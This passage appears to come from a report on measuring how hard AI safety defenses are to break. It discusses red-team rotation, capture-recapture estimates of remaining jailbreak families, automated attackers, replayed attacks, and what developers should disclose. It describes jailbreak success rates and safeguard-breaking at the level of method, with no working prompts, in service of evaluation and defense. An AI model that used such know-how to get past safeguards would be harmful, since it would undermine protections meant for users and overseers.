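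FAR.AI's leaderboard may contain an example of attackers who think alike. Timm and colleagues ranked ten combinations of model and misuse domain by how often attacks succeeded, once for random attacks and once for expert-built attacks. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.93. They conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than finding different ones. However, both sets of attacks drew on the same pool of techniques, so some agreement was to be expected.

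Tests on real documents confirm that the estimate tends to be too low. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) applied several versions of the method to inspections of software requirements. Most versions underestimated the number of defects, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. This is partly because some defects are easier to find than others, so several inspectors find the same easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

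More elaborate formulas allow for this, and Briand and colleagues recommend one of them. The most general model they tested gives inspector *i* a chance pᵢ × pⱼ of finding defect *j*, where pᵢ is the inspector's skill and pⱼ is how easy the defect is to find. Even this model assumes that the same defects are easy for every inspector. Teams A and B don't fit it, because family 1 is easiest for team A and family 3 is easiest for team B.

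Using the same team twice is the extreme case of using two teams that think alike. Geer describes another way of counting animals, in which the biologist removes each catch and sees how much smaller the next one is. If the first catch is n₁ and the second is n₂, the estimated total is n₁² / (n₁ − n₂). If a red team finds 12 families, waits for the patches and then finds 4 more in the same number of hours, the estimate is 144 / 8 = 18, which would suggest that only two remain. But the method assumes that the team is about equally likely to find every family, and families the team never thinks of don't affect the estimate.

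The result also depends on what counts as one find. Jain and colleagues had three AI models attack each defender model in 21 simulated tasks. No two attackers succeeded with exactly the same text, so counting texts gives no overlap and an infinite estimate. Counting tasks gives a more sensible result. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in nine tasks and another copy of Gemini in eight, with five in common. The formula gives about 14 breakable tasks, of which the two attackers found 12. When the researchers later ran more attacks on three of the tasks, they found a thirteenth breakable task.

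Even a correct count of the remaining families doesn't give the cost to break. If a team finds each of 12 remaining families at an average rate of once per 1,000 hours, it will need about 83 hours on average to find the first. If the rate is once per 60 hours, it will need 5.

A developer can also check how thorough a team is by leaving known weaknesses in place, a practice that *Vulnerability Forecasting* mentions for software testers. The developer could restore ten weaknesses that earlier teams had found, using a private copy of the defense. If the new team finds only two of them, its failure to find any new ones is weak evidence that few remain.

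### Retrained attackers and refreshed suites

A developer can retrain an automated attacker from scratch for each version, so nothing it learned from attacking the old version carries over to the new one. The developer can also repeat the first attack on the same version as often as they like, and several runs with different random starting points show how much of the result is luck. With human teams, the same design would require new people every time.

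Evaluators should clear the attacker's memory between versions of the defense but keep it between attempts on the same version. Jain and colleagues tested the effect of memory between attempts in three of their tasks, with up to 15 attempts per run. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while attackers without that history never succeeded.

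Retraining doesn't change the kinds of attacks the attacker tends to try, however, so if the developer patches what the attacker finds each time, the defense will gradually fit the training program. The developer could reduce this problem by reserving one training program for measurement and never training the defense on its results, or by changing the program between versions.

Public attack prompts lose their value quickly. Timm and colleagues rewrote the ones they used because they expected companies to have patched the exact wording. A new edition of an attack suite also needs some new techniques, since developers may have trained on the old ones.

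When the suite and the defense both change, the scores no longer show which change mattered. The tester can again use the two-by-two comparison, running the old and new suites on both the old and new versions of the defense. If the new version resists the old suite far better than the new suite, tuning to the old suite is a likely explanation.

Saved attacks can also fail even when the model hasn't changed. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks three times each against the model each had originally beaten, and only 67% of the trials succeeded. A developer who replayed such attacks only after a patch might credit the patch with stopping a third of them, so the developer also needs to replay them against the unpatched version. Against the other two models in the study, just 12% of trials succeeded, so a suite built by attacking one model may be nearly useless for measuring another.

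### The price of rotation

Rotating red teams uses up skilled testers. Testing the old and new versions for 30 hours each would cost about $9,000 at the invented rate of $150 an hour, which a large AI company can easily afford. Finding skilled testers may be harder than paying them, since even Anthropic's large paid program missed universal jailbreaks that outside experts found. A developer with few experts could save them for major versions and use larger, less skilled groups in between.

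Confidentiality is a stronger objection. If a new team of four attacks each of six versions, 24 people rather than four will know how to get dangerous answers, and one of them might leak the method. Vetting reduces this risk but also shrinks the pool, a point Maillart and colleagues make about private bug bounties, where companies choose whom to invite. A company that accepts only people with government clearance may also get teams with similar training, which defeats part of the purpose of rotating them. For the most dangerous subjects, a small and stable group may be the better choice, as long as the developer doesn't present the hours that group takes to break the defenses as the hours a typical attacker would need.

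Replacing a team also means losing what it has learned. An experienced team may find deep flaws that no newcomer would find in a week. In the Go experiment, the ninth attacker beat the program at search depths where both newcomers failed. The developer can avoid this loss by keeping the old team to find and help repair weaknesses, while new teams produce a second estimate. It should then publish both estimates, because either could be lower.

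Changing the red team also means results can't be compared over time, unless each new team also attacks the same old version as a baseline. Even that baseline can shift, because jailbreaks for an old model spread online and later teams will know them. The old version then takes less time to break each year, which makes the new one look better by comparison. The AI Security Institute's ten-minute break, which used a known public attack, shows how large the effect can be.

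### What an effort claim should disclose

A company that can't afford a rotation can still publish enough for readers to judge its estimate. A full disclosure for the final version in the three-family example might look like this, with invented details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who attacked | Teams A and B, each with four professional testers. Team B was chosen for its experience with other languages. |
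| Earlier exposure | Team A attacked both earlier versions, and the developer patched what it found. Team B had never attacked the product, and had ten hours of practice on another version. |
| Patch rounds | Two, both based on team A's findings. |
| Stopping rule | The developer fixed the length of both tests in advance and agreed to publish either result. |
| Access | Ordinary accounts, without the filter's confidence scores. The developer could not read the logs during testing. |
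| Results by team | Team A found nothing in 40 hours. Team B found three separate attacks in 10 hours. |

A reader who saw only the first half of the last entry would conclude that the defense takes at least 13 hours to break, but the full entry shows that a team the developer hadn't tuned against needed about 3.3 hours per find.

The hours also need explaining, because testers measure them in different ways. Sharma and colleagues divided Anthropic's usage logs into short periods and counted those in which a participant was active. They chose the period length that brought the total closest to the hours participants had reported in a survey. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the published total too high. A developer should therefore say whether its hours come from logs or from memory, and whether they include time spent reading, building tools and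 following ideas that led nowhere.
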